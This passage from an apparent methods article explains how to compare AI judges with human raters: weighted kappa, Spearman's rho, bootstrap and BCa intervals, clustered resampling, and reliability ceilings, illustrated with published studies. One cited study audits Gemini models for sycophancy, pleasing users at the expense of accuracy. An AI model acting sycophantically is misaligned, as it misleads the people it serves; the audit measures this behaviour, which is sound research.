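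Quadratic-weighted agreement without a chance correction avoids kappa's sudden drop, but readers can't tell a good value from a bad one. If two instructors each award the point to 90% of drafts on a yes-or-no criterion, they will match on about 82% even if their judgments are unrelated. The weights also depend on the length of the scale. A one-point gap counts as 0 agreement on a scale of 0 to 1, 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 2 and 0.94 on a five-point scale, so an average over criteria of different lengths is hard to interpret. The low correlations in *Exposía* may partly reflect skew, but they could also arise because instructors often disagreed about which drafts deserved the point.

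To compare language models with the instructors, Zyska and colleagues prefer a measure of how much the distributions of human and model scores differ over raw agreement. They warn that when human scores are uncertain, a model can appear to match the human majority as well as humans match each other, and they saw this illusion with raw quadratic-weighted kappa.

A related option is the share of items on which two raters' scores differ by at most one point. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports it together with QWK because both the human and the AI scores in that study were concentrated around their means. This measure is easy to understand but very forgiving. In the ten-item example, it is 100% between the humans and also 100% between Rater 1 and the AI, even though those two never give the same score to an item.

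The next table shows all these measures for the ten-item example and the ten skewed answers. AC2 and raw agreement use quadratic weights and a five-point scale.

| | Ten-item example: two humans | Ten-item example: AI and a human, on average | Skewed answers: two raters | Skewed answers: constant AI and a rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Raw quadratic agreement | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
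| AC2 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| QWK | 0.81 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Linear kappa | 0.65 | 0.29 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Rho | 0.84 | 0.92 | −0.11 | undefined |

In the ten-item example, every measure except rho puts the AI below the human-human baseline, though the gap in raw agreement looks trivial. In the skewed data, every measure that is high for the raters is at least as high for the AI that gives every item the same score. So a coefficient can be insensitive to skew only if it gives credit for agreement that raters can reach without telling items apart.

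### Verbal labels and the 0.70 threshold

Researchers often describe kappa values using labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Beyond Holistic Scores* applies nearly the same bands to QWK, with "poor" for the lowest.

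Vanbelle and colleagues advise against labels such as "substantial" for three reasons. First, the boundaries are subjective. A value of 0.70 might be adequate for the heart rates of recreational runners but not for deciding whether to intervene in a birth. Second, the labels hide uncertainty, since 0.71 is "substantial" whether the lower confidence limit is 0.69 or 0.49. Third, researchers use the same labels for every version of kappa. In the ten-item example, the two humans' four one-point disagreements result in "moderate" agreement by ordinary kappa (0.46), "substantial" agreement by linear kappa (0.65) and "almost perfect" agreement by QWK (0.81).

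For automated essay scoring, according to Doewes and colleagues, criteria by Williamson and others require a QWK of at least 0.70, after rounding, between automated and human scores. The comparison is meaningful only if the human scores are themselves reliable. The criteria also include measures other than QWK. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), which follows them, also reports exact agreement and the standardised mean difference, the gap between the average scores in units of standard deviation. In the ten-item example, that gap is almost a full standard deviation, which would make the AI's leniency obvious even without QWK.

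Because QWK depends on how much the items differ, the same raters can pass the 0.70 threshold on one set of essays and fail it on another. If two raters' scores have the same mean and standard deviation, and a mean squared difference of 0.4, their QWK reaches 0.70 only if that standard deviation is at least 0.82 points. A threshold set for QWK also doesn't suit linear kappa, and Doewes and colleagues point out that changing the weights requires a new threshold.

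Neither the labels nor the 0.70 threshold carries over to rho, which ignores severity and spread and so can't be converted into a QWK.

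## Bootstrap confidence intervals when few items were rated

A QWK of 0.71 describes the items that two raters happened to score. Another batch would have given a different value, and with ten or fifteen items it could have been very different. A confidence interval gives a range for the value the same raters would reach if they scored the whole population of similar items. The method used to compute a 95% interval should capture that value in 95% of studies. Vanbelle and colleagues reviewed studies on fetal heart recordings and noticed that researchers seldom reported such intervals, and that those who did weren't always clear about how they had computed them.

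The bootstrap is a general way to get a confidence interval, and it works the same way for rho and QWK. It treats the rated items as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them.

### Resampling whole items

For n rated items, the steps are:

1. Draw n items at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the raters' scores for an item together.
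3. Recompute the statistic on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The result is called a percentile interval. In the ten-item example, one possible resample is items 3, 7, 7, 1, 10, 5, 2, 7, 9 and 4. It contains item 7 three times and leaves out items 6 and 8. For the two humans, this resample has a QWK of 0.76 and a rho of 0.79, compared with 0.81 and 0.84 in the original data.

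Step 2 matters because resampling each rater's scores separately would have the same effect as shuffling them, and the results would scatter around zero.

Drawing more resamples makes the limits steadier but adds no information about the items. Published studies typically use between 1,000 and 10,000.

The bootstrap for Rater 1 and the AI needs no random draws. The AI always scores one point higher than Rater 1, so QWK in a resample depends only on the variance of Rater 1's scores, and the probability of every possible value can be calculated exactly. The QWK of 0.68 has a percentile interval from 0.44 to 0.76, which extends much further below the estimate than above it.

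Rho between these two raters is 1 in the original data and in every resample, so its interval runs from 1 to 1. That interval understates the uncertainty that comes from rating only ten items. The bootstrap only reuses the observed items, so it can't produce a disagreement that none of them contains.

*Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) reports on two medical students who rated images of patients swallowing and rated them again two weeks later. On some criteria a student's two sets of ratings matched perfectly, and the table gives a kappa of 1.00 with no standard error. A perfect result from a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters who disagree on one item in ten on average will still match on all of 20 items about 12% of the time.

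### The bias-corrected and accelerated interval

The percentile interval works best when resamples scatter symmetrically around the original value. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval makes two corrections for when they don't. It uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles:

$$\alpha = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z)}\right)$$

Here Φ converts a normal score into a proportion, and z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula gives the usual 2.5% and 97.5%.

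The first correction, z₀, is for bias. It is the share of resamples with a value below the original one, converted to a normal score. If exactly half of them fall below, z₀ is zero. The second, a, is called the acceleration, and it allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. To estimate it, the analyst leaves out each item in turn and recomputes the statistic. If θ₍ᵢ₎ is the value without item i and θ̄ is the average of these values, then

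$$a = \frac{\sum_i (\bar{\theta} - \theta_{(i)})^3}{6\left[\sum_i (\bar{\theta} - \theta_{(i)})^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

For QWK between Rater 1 and the AI, 66% of resamples give a value below the original 0.68, so the bias correction z₀ is 0.41. Resampled values tend to be low because repeated items make a resample less varied than the original data, and QWK falls when the items differ less. With ten items, the variance is 10% smaller on average. Leaving out an answer that Rater 1 scored 1 or 4 gives a QWK of 0.64, and leaving out any other gives 0.69, so the acceleration a is about 0.02. The BCa limits are then the 13.8th and 99.8th percentiles, and the interval moves up from 0.44–0.76 to 0.55–0.79.

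The corrections can also move an interval down. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, Ruscio (2008) drew 50 items from an artificial population with a rho of 0.50 and happened to get a sample with a rho of 0.72. The percentile interval (0.53 to 0.86) missed the true value, but the BCa interval (0.49 to 0.84) just included it.

BCa can't produce an interval for the perfect rho between Rater 1 and the AI. No resample gives a rho below 1, so the bias correction z₀ is minus infinity and the formula is undefined.

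### Formula intervals

There are also formulas for an interval around rho. The usual approach converts rho with Fisher's transformation, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its distribution more nearly normal. It then adds and subtracts a multiple of a standard error and converts the limits back. Bonett and Wright proposed this standard error in 2000:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho^2/2}{n - 3}}$$

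With a multiplier of 1.96, a rho of 0.55 has these 95% intervals:

| Items | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

With 15 items, the number in one published set of bar-examination answers, a rho of 0.55 is compatible with anything from almost no association to a very strong one. Ruscio takes the multiplier from the t distribution, which allows for small samples. This would widen the first interval, which excludes zero, to between −0.05 and 0.86. A researcher who checks only whether the interval includes zero would therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on the method.

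### How often the intervals are right

An interval's coverage is the share of studies in which it contains the true value. Ruscio measured coverage by simulating ratings on scales of four or five categories, with true rhos from 0 to 0.9 and samples of 25 to 200 items. The study used 1,000 samples for each of 176 combinations of settings. The next table counts the combinations in which coverage was close to 95% (between 93.65% and 96.35%).

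| Method | Coverage too low | Close to 95% | Coverage too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCa bootstrap | 8 | 158 | 10 |
| Formula of Fieller, Hartley and Pearson | 41 | 113 | 22 |
| Formula of Caruso and Cliff | 39 | 118 | 19 |
| Formula of Bonett and Wright | 33 | 98 | 45 |

The formula intervals did worst when rho was high and most ratings fell at one end of the scale, as often happens when AI judges grade good answers. The intervals were too narrow in those conditions. BCa intervals performed well there, but their coverage became erratic in the smallest samples, which had 25 items. Ruscio didn't test smaller samples or the percentile interval, so these results only weakly support using any of the methods with ten or fifteen items.

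The evidence on kappa is patchier. *Confidence intervals for the kappa parameter, with application to the semiconductor industry* compared five methods for unweighted kappa when agreement is nearly perfect and raters use some categories much more than others. None was consistently best, but a bias-corrected bootstrap generally did well. According to *Exact one-sided confidence limits for Cohen's kappa as a measurement of agreement*, neither bootstrap nor large-sample intervals guarantee the stated coverage. The paper derives exact limits for two raters and yes-or-no items.

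Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa's standard error becomes usable with between 20 and 100 items, depending on how many categories the scale has. An earlier estimate was 200. But they studied raters who agree only by chance. When raters agree well, kappa's distribution is more skewed because the true value is close to its maximum, so their minimum may be too low.

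QWK depends on the covariance of the raw scores, so studies of Pearson's correlation are also relevant. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found that bootstrap intervals for Pearson's correlation performed acceptably if at least one of the variables was normally distributed. If neither was, the intervals needed more than 200 observations to perform acceptably. Scores from 1 to 5 are never normally distributed, though the distributions in that study may have been further from normal than typical ratings.

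### Seven items

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides an example of a very small sample. Ansari rated how ready 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use were, from 1 (currently deployable) to 4 (speculative). To check the ratings, an engineer with no previous involvement in the paper independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five, and on each of the other two Ansari gave a 1 and the engineer a 2.

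QWK was 0.74, linear kappa 0.63 and unweighted kappa 0.53. Ansari had committed to quadratic weights in advance. Ansari warns against reading too much into the result, since QWK would have been 0.87 if the raters had agreed on one more mechanism. QWK also depends heavily on one of their agreements. Ansari gave five mechanisms a 1, and the published kappas are possible only if the raters agreed on the other two, giving one a 2 and the other a 3. Without the mechanism that both rated 3, QWK would be 0.33.

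These reconstructed ratings are enough to compute the bootstrap distribution exactly. A resample that contains only the five mechanisms Ansari rated 1 makes Ansari a constant rater, which happens with probability (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%. Rho is then undefined, while QWK is 0 if the engineer's scores vary and undefined if both raters gave every drawn item a 1. Such resamples are called degenerate. A few others make only the engineer constant, which brings the total probability of a degenerate resample to 9.7%.

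| | QWK | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the original seven items | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Resamples in which it is undefined | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| Resamples in which it is exactly 0 | 9.5% | 0% |
| Resamples in which it is exactly 1 | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 95% percentile interval, leaving out undefined values | 0 to 1 | 0.26 to 1 |
| 95% percentile interval, counting undefined values as 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The percentile interval for QWK runs from 0 to 1, so it rules out only agreement worse than chance. A 90% interval would be just as wide. The upper limit is certainly too high, because a true QWK of 1 would require raters who never disagree, and these two have already disagreed.

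Rho is undefined in any resample where a rater gave every item the same rating. QWK is 0 in most of these resamples, so they still count toward its interval. If the analyst leaves out undefined values, or software silently drops them, rho can look more certain than QWK for the same data only because those resamples are missing.

Ruscio also discarded and redrew any resample in which a rater's scores were all the same. That was harmless because there were very few of them, but here almost a tenth of resamples are affected. A researcher with so few items should report the share of such resamples and check whether the confidence limits change when the coefficient for them is set to zero instead.

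This risk depends as much on how many categories a rater uses as on how many items were rated. In the ten-item example, Rater 1 uses four scores fairly evenly, and only about one resample in 80,000 contains the same Rater 1 score for every item.

Repeated items cause a milder problem in all resamples. A resample of ten items contains about 6.5 different ones on average. Copies of the same item always tie with each other, even if the rater scored from 0 to 100 and originally had no ties. Each resample therefore needs new average ranks, and the shortcut formula for rho should never be used inside a bootstrap.

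With so few items, random resampling isn't really necessary. The seven mechanisms include only four different pairs of scores, so there are 120 distinct resamples, and a program can go through all of them. *An Exact Bootstrap Confidence Interval for κ in Small Samples* (Klar, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2002) proposed an exact version of the bootstrap for kappa. An exact calculation removes the randomness of the draws, but it doesn't add any information to the seven items.

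### Larger samples with few informative items

Even a much larger sample can have only a few items that determine the result. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. An AI judge scored 8,830 responses, and a panel of five people rated 73 of them as a check. The judge and the panel had a kappa of 0.78 on whether a response was sycophantic, with a bootstrap interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

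The interval is this wide because the panel found only nine sycophantic responses. The judge caught six of them, missed three and raised no false alarms. About 4.7% of resamples contain none of the three misses and so have a kappa of 1, which is enough to raise the upper limit to 1.00. As in the seven-item study, that limit can't be right, because the judge has already made mistakes.

This kappa also measures agreement on a yes-or-no verdict. The judge's 1-to-5 sycophancy scores had a rho of only 0.23 with the panel's average scores. By the formula above, the 95% interval for this rho runs from about zero to 0.44, so the data are only weak evidence that the judge can tell mild sycophancy from severe.

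Keough gave priority to responses on which the judge's repeated votes differed, so the 73 rated responses are probably harder than average. Both intervals come from resampling those 73, so they describe the uncertainty for other hard cases, not for all 8,830 responses.

Keough also encountered a constant rater without resampling. Two panel members had 18 responses in common, and one gave all 18 the same label. Keough treated this pair's kappa as undefined and averaged the other nine pairs to get 0.58, but reported that counting it as zero would give 0.52. If the other member used both labels, the pair's kappa is exactly 0 and the correct average is 0.52.

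### Comparing two concordances

Researchers often want to know whether one concordance is higher than another, for example whether an AI agrees with a human more closely than a second human does. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap is not a valid test of this.

If two independent estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. Estimates from the same items are usually positively correlated, so a smaller difference can be significant. With a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 2.0 standard errors is enough.

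In a paired bootstrap, the analyst computes both concordances on each resample of items and subtracts one from the other. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the ends of the interval, and the difference is significant if the interval excludes zero.

In the ten-item example, the AI and Rater 1 have the same rho with Rater 2 in every resample, so the difference is always zero, even though the two separate intervals would be wide. For QWK, the difference is clear even with ten items. Rater 1's QWK with Rater 2 is higher than the AI's in about 99% of paired bootstrap resamples, because the AI's extra point lowers its agreement almost regardless of which answers are drawn.

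Vanbelle and Albert, in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, use the bootstrap to compare two questionnaires for detecting depression in 50 patients. One had a kappa of 0.54 with the medical diagnosis and the other 0.75, but the paired interval for the difference included zero. Pairing made the comparison more precise, though 50 patients were still too few to distinguish the questionnaires. Their test implies a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference, compared with 0.18 if the two kappas had come from different patients.

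The bootstrap test also detects differences slightly too often. When Vanbelle and Albert simulated three equal kappas with 50 to 100 items, the test found a false difference in 5.6% to 8.9% of data sets, instead of the intended 5%. If a confidence interval only just excludes zero, the difference is therefore somewhat doubtful, especially with fewer than 50 items.

A paired test would be useful in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which evaluates methods in which language models write the reward functions used to train simulated robots. Two of its authors rated video clips for whether the robot completed its task and whether it moved naturally. Their ratings had a rho of 0.83 for completion, on 24 clips, and 0.54 for naturalness, on 17 clips. The paper concludes that humans agree more on completion. This may well be right, but by the formula above, the separate intervals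 are 0.60 to 0.93 and 0.04 to 0.82, which overlap a good deal. A paired bootstrap on the clips that both people rated on both questions would test this better.

### Items that come in clusters

The ordinary bootstrap assumes that each item is an independent draw from the population. This assumption is wrong if, for example, a data set contains five answers to each of ten questions. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so these 50 answers carry less information than 50 unrelated ones. The solution is to draw whole clusters (here, questions) with replacement and include every item in each cluster drawn.

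*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* resamples tasks to get a confidence interval for rho between human completion ratings and the automatic benchmark score. For 70 clips from five tasks in which robots assist people, rho was 0.36, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.76. A formula that treats the clips as independent would give 0.13 to 0.55, about half as wide.

Another group had 67 clips but only two tasks, walking and crawling. A resample of two tasks can contain only walking, only crawling or one of each, which is too little variety for an interval. The paper therefore resampled individual clips, which gave an interval of 0.04 to 0.47 for a rho of 0.26. The paper warns that this interval is optimistic. The interval looks narrower than the one for five tasks mainly because it leaves out the variation between tasks.

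Vanbelle estimates that clustering increases the uncertainty by roughly a factor of 1 + κ_c(k − 1), known as the design effect, where k is the number of items per cluster and κ_c is the kappa between items in the same cluster. In Vanbelle's simulations, ignoring clusters led to far too many false positives once κ_c was above 0.3. Resampling clusters mostly kept the false positive rate near 5%, even with only 20 clusters.

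Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. The sycophancy audit reused 350 prompts, with about 25 responses to each. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.17, but by Keough's calculation this gives a design effect of 5.15. The 8,830 responses therefore carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the intervals that ignore the grouping by prompt are about 2.3 times too narrow.

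### Other raters

Resampling items shows how much a result depends on which items were rated. It can't show how the result would change with different raters, because every resample uses the same ones. In the governance study, an interval for QWK would describe how well Ansari and this engineer might agree on other mechanisms. An engineer who found the descriptions easier or harder to apply could have a quite different QWK with Ansari.

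This limits many comparisons between AI and humans, which rely on two or three human raters. Keough was one of the five people on the sycophancy panel, and three of the five were family members. Resampling the 73 responses cannot show whether strangers would have agreed with the judge equally well.

Resampling the raters as well as the items would work with a large panel, but not with two raters, because half of all draws would pick the same rater twice and compare two identical sets of ratings, which agree perfectly. The only real remedy is to recruit more raters. Vanbelle and colleagues provide a procedure for choosing the numbers of raters and patients together before a study begins.

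AI raters vary in the same way. Keough had four AI judges score 1,200 responses three times each. About a third of the variation in scores did not come from differences between the responses. Roughly half of that third came from differences between judges, and the rest from the same judge giving different scores on repeated attempts. Keough's main analysis ran one judge three times and took the majority verdict, which reduces only the variation within a judge, about half of the noise.

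### How many items show that an AI is too harsh

Showing that one rater scores more harshly than another can take fewer items than measuring how closely they agree. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open-weight language models with human scores on three essay collections. For each model, prompt and scoring criterion, they looked for the smallest number of essays at which a 95% bootstrap interval for the average difference between AI and human scores excluded zero. They started with five essays and added five at a time, with 10,000 resamples at each step.

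The minimum number of essays needed was typically 5 to 10, but it reached 1,460 in one case, and in two of 200 cases the full data set wasn't enough. Models graded grammar harshly, often by a full point out of five, so five essays were usually enough to reveal it. The minimum of 1,460 was for Llama 3.1 70B on a collection with a six-point scale, where the model's scores averaged only 0.05 points below the human scores. With a shorter prompt, they averaged 0.39 points below, and 20 essays were enough.

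A simple formula closely approximates these minimums. If b is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences for individual essays, the interval should just exclude zero at about (1.96 s/b)² essays. For Llama with the shorter prompt, the published spreads, average difference and QWK imply an s of about 0.80, and the formula gives 16 essays, which rounds up to 20 in steps of five. Halving the average difference would quadruple the number of essays needed.

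Based on the formula, the published minimums also seem too low for planning a study. With that many essays, an average sample only just reaches significance, so a study using a single set of essays would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many essays.

Kucia and colleagues recommend using small sets of human-scored essays to correct an AI's severity, but this requires knowing how much the AI's scores differ from the humans'. With 20 essays and an s of 0.80, the estimated difference of 0.39 points would have a margin of error of about 0.35. Twenty essays would also be too few to show much about whether the model ranks essays as humans do, since a rho of 0.55 would have a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.81.

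## What makes an AI-human and a human-human comparison fair

To find out whether an AI rates as well as an additional person would, researchers should compute the AI-human and human-human concordances using the same statistic, items and scale. Each concordance should also compare one rater's scores with one other rater's scores. A paired bootstrap can show whether the gap between the two concordances is larger than chance would produce, but the gap means little if researchers computed them in different ways.

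Breaking any of these conditions can create a gap between AI-human and human-human agreement that is unrelated to rating skill. Differences in severity count in QWK but not in rho. Both statistics tend to be higher when items vary more in quality and when the scale is finer. An average of several people's scores contains less error than one person's, so it is easier to match.

### Alpha for the humans, rho for the AI

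*SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can infer people's interests from their social media posts and use those interests in conversation. Two AI judges scored the models' replies from 0 to 5 for fluency, concreteness and coverage of the user's interests. To check the judges, three people scored 30 of the replies.

| | Fluency | Concreteness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
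| Krippendorff's alpha between the three people | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Rho between GPT-5.5 and the human average | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Rho between Qwen3.7-Max and the human average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude only that both judges track human rankings. The first two rows don't show that GPT-5.5 is almost as good as a person, because the measures differ in two ways that favour the AI. Krippendorff's alpha, like QWK, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it falls when one person is stricter than another, while rho does not. Alpha also compares individual people, while the AI's rho uses the average of three people's ratings.

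In the ten-item example, the two humans have an ordinal alpha of 0.85, and the AI has a rho of 0.95 with their average. The AI would therefore come out ahead in a table like the one above. When alpha is used for both comparisons, the AI's alpha with each human averages 0.59, far below the 0.85 between the two humans.

The choice of replies may also have helped GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues took ten replies that GPT-5.5 had scored low, ten it had scored in the middle and ten it had scored high. This guarantees a wide spread in GPT-5.5's own scores, which tends to raise its correlations more than those of the people or Qwen3.7-Max.

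### Averaging cancels individual error

Classical test theory treats each score as the item's true score plus an error. Suppose 60% of the variance in one human's scores comes from true differences between items and 40% comes from error. That human's reliability is 0.60. If a second human is equally reliable and makes unrelated errors, their scores share only the true part, so they correlate at 0.60.

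The mean of their scores keeps the full true variance of 0.60 but only half the error variance, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Its reliability is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. In general, if R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the mean of k raters has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Now add an AI of exactly human quality, with the same true variance and the same amount of independent error. Its correlation with each human is 0.60, but its correlation with their mean is

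$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{1.00 \times 0.80}} = \sqrt{0.60 \times 0.75} = 0.67$$

A scorer with no error would reach √0.75 = 0.87 rather than 1, because the mean still contains some human error.

| People averaged | Reliability of the mean | Correlation of a human-quality AI with the mean | Correlation of a perfect scorer with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
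| 3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

So an AI that is no better than a human appears to outperform the humans, with a correlation of 0.67 against their 0.60. An AI with a reliability of only 0.48 would correlate at 0.60 with the mean of two people, matching the human-human correlation, but at just 0.54 with either person.

When single raters are compared, a good AI can still agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. In the top row, a perfect scorer would correlate at 0.77 with each person, while two people correlate at 0.60.

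The effect is visible in real ratings. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Mistral Large 2 score 1,600 summaries that three experts had also rated. For relevance, alpha was 0.40 among the experts and 0.30 between Mistral and a single expert. Comparing Mistral with the experts' median score instead gave 0.38, which made it look nearly tied with the experts. For coherence, the three figures were 0.55, 0.42 and 0.49.

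Mistral's score was the median of 20 attempts, which removes some of its random error. This tests the judge fairly only if researchers will also run it 20 times in practice.

By the same arithmetic, if alpha approximates one person's reliability in the social media study, an equally reliable fourth person would have correlated with the three-person average at about 0.85 for fluency, 0.79 for concreteness and 0.74 for coverage. Against these values, GPT-5.5's shortfall is more than twice as large as the published figures suggest. But with only 30 replies, the 95% intervals around GPT-5.5's correlations include all three values, so GPT-5.5 might still be as good as a person.

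Zhang and colleagues also call the judges' correlations of 0.52 to 0.58 for coverage a plausible upper bound for automatic scoring, but these are only what two particular judges achieved. By the calculation above, a perfect scorer would reach about 0.92.

### Two reference values for essay scoring

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two reference values for QWK from this reasoning. Both apply when researchers compare an AI with the mean or sum of two human scores. If R₁ is the reliability of one human and R₂ that of the mean of two, then

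$$\text{human-like ceiling} = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}, \qquad \text{theoretical ceiling} = \sqrt{R_2}$$

These are the 0.67 and 0.87 in the example. The name "human-like ceiling" is a little misleading, because an AI with smaller errors than a human's can exceed it, and only the theoretical ceiling is meant as a maximum. Researchers can use intraclass correlations to estimate both ceilings from the two human scores that most essay collections include.

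The formulas describe correlations. They apply to QWK only if the AI's scores have the same mean and spread as the average human score, because QWK's penalties for differences in severity and spread then disappear.

Uto checked the theoretical ceiling by simulating 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10. Two simulated raters gave the true scores plus random errors, and a perfect scorer gave the true scores. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

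| Standard deviation of rater error | QWK between the two raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | QWK of the perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The perfect scorer came within about 0.01 of the theoretical ceiling each time. It fell slightly short partly because true scores vary less than scores that contain errors, so the spreads didn't quite match. The simulation had no AI of human quality, so it tested the human-like ceiling less directly.

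The gap between the two raters' QWK and the ceilings grows as the raters become less reliable, so human-human QWK is most misleading as a target for an AI when the human scores are least reliable.

On real essays, the choice of target changes the conclusion. Uto trained a scoring model on two public essay collections, ASAP and ELLIPSE. The model was based on BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. ASAP contains eight sets of school essays, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners with separate scores for six traits.

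| Average QWK | Between two humans | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The BERT model beat the human-human QWK on five of the eight ASAP sets and five of the six ELLIPSE traits, but it beat the human-like ceiling on only three ASAP sets and none of the traits. A researcher who used human-human QWK as the target would have concluded that the model was better than a human on most ELLIPSE traits, when it was slightly worse on all six.

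Stronger models pass the fairer test. One published model averaged 0.82 on ASAP, and another averaged 0.69 on ELLIPSE. Both scores are above the human-like ceiling and well below the theoretical one. These comparisons are approximate because the models' developers used somewhat different target scores or test essays.

### Shared biases and different standards

The ceilings assume that the raters' errors are independent and equally large. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, an ideal scorer may not reach the theoretical ceiling, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all make.

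Suppose two raters correlate at 0.60, with quality accounting for 0.45 of the variance and a shared preference for long answers accounting for 0.15. The formula still gives 0.87 as a perfect scorer's correlation with the raters' mean. A scorer that responds only to quality would correlate at 0.75, while one that also rewards length would reach 0.87. This is a particular concern for models trained on human scores, since they can learn the raters' habits along with their judgment.

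The formulas also treat every difference between raters as error. If two teachers never make a mistake, but one cares more about argument and the other about style, their scores might correlate at 0.60. An AI that always gave the average of their scores would correlate at 1 with the mean, above the supposed maximum of 0.87. It would also correlate at 0.89 with each teacher, so it would look like a better rater than either of them, even though it applies a compromise that both might reject.

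Omar and colleagues simulated a related problem, with a larger and a smaller group of raters with different standards. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed their replacement test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. If both standards matter, Omar and colleagues recommend testing the AI within each group separately, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group.

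Disagreement between people can also hide an AI's mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues divided the summaries by how far the experts agreed on them:

| Coherence ratings | Alpha among the experts | Alpha between Mistral and the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Three different scores from the experts (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| The same score from all three experts (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 |

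One argument is that an AI seems to match humans mainly because of the items on which humans disagree. Even random scores can look good on these items, because when two people give different scores, their exact agreement is zero, and a third score picked at random can't do worse.

The split is useful for finding the AI's errors, but the last row isn't a fair comparison. Selecting summaries on which all three experts agree makes their alpha 1 by definition, and a fourth expert would probably have disagreed with them on some. It would be fairer to select the summaries on which two experts agree, then compare both the third expert and the AI with those two.

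### When a human's own score is in the average

Researchers sometimes try to treat humans and the AI alike by comparing each of them with the same human average. This favors the humans, because each human's own score, including its errors, is part of that average.

With the earlier reliability of 0.60, each of two humans would correlate at 0.89 with the mean of both their ratings. A perfect scorer would reach only 0.87, so an AI could correlate more highly than the humans only by sharing their errors. With three humans, each would correlate at 0.86 with the mean of all three, compared with 0.70 for an AI of the same quality. In the ten-item example, Rater 1's rho is 0.84 with Rater 2 but 0.95 with the average of the two, and QWK rises from 0.81 to 0.95.

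Leaving one person out makes the comparison fair. With three humans, the researcher compares the first with the mean of the other two, compares the AI with that same mean, and then repeats both comparisons leaving out the second and then the third. An AI that rates as well as a human and the person left out would both correlate at 0.67 with the mean of the remaining two.

Neuroscientists use the same method to estimate how well a perfect model could predict noisy brain scans. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* explains that correlating each person's data with a group mean that includes that person slightly overestimates the limit, while leaving the person out gives a lower bound. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the higher estimate as overfitted. An AI can exceed the lower estimate because the mean of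 the remaining people still contains noise.

Calderon and colleagues built their Alternative Annotator Test on this idea. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one human.
2. For each item, measure how close the AI's score and that human's score are to the remaining humans' scores.
3. Count the share of items on which the AI is at least as close as the human, and the share on which the human is at least as close as the AI. Ties count for both.
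4. Test whether the AI's share is higher than the human's share minus a small allowance for the lower cost of AI ratings.
5. Repeat for every human, with a correction for running several tests.

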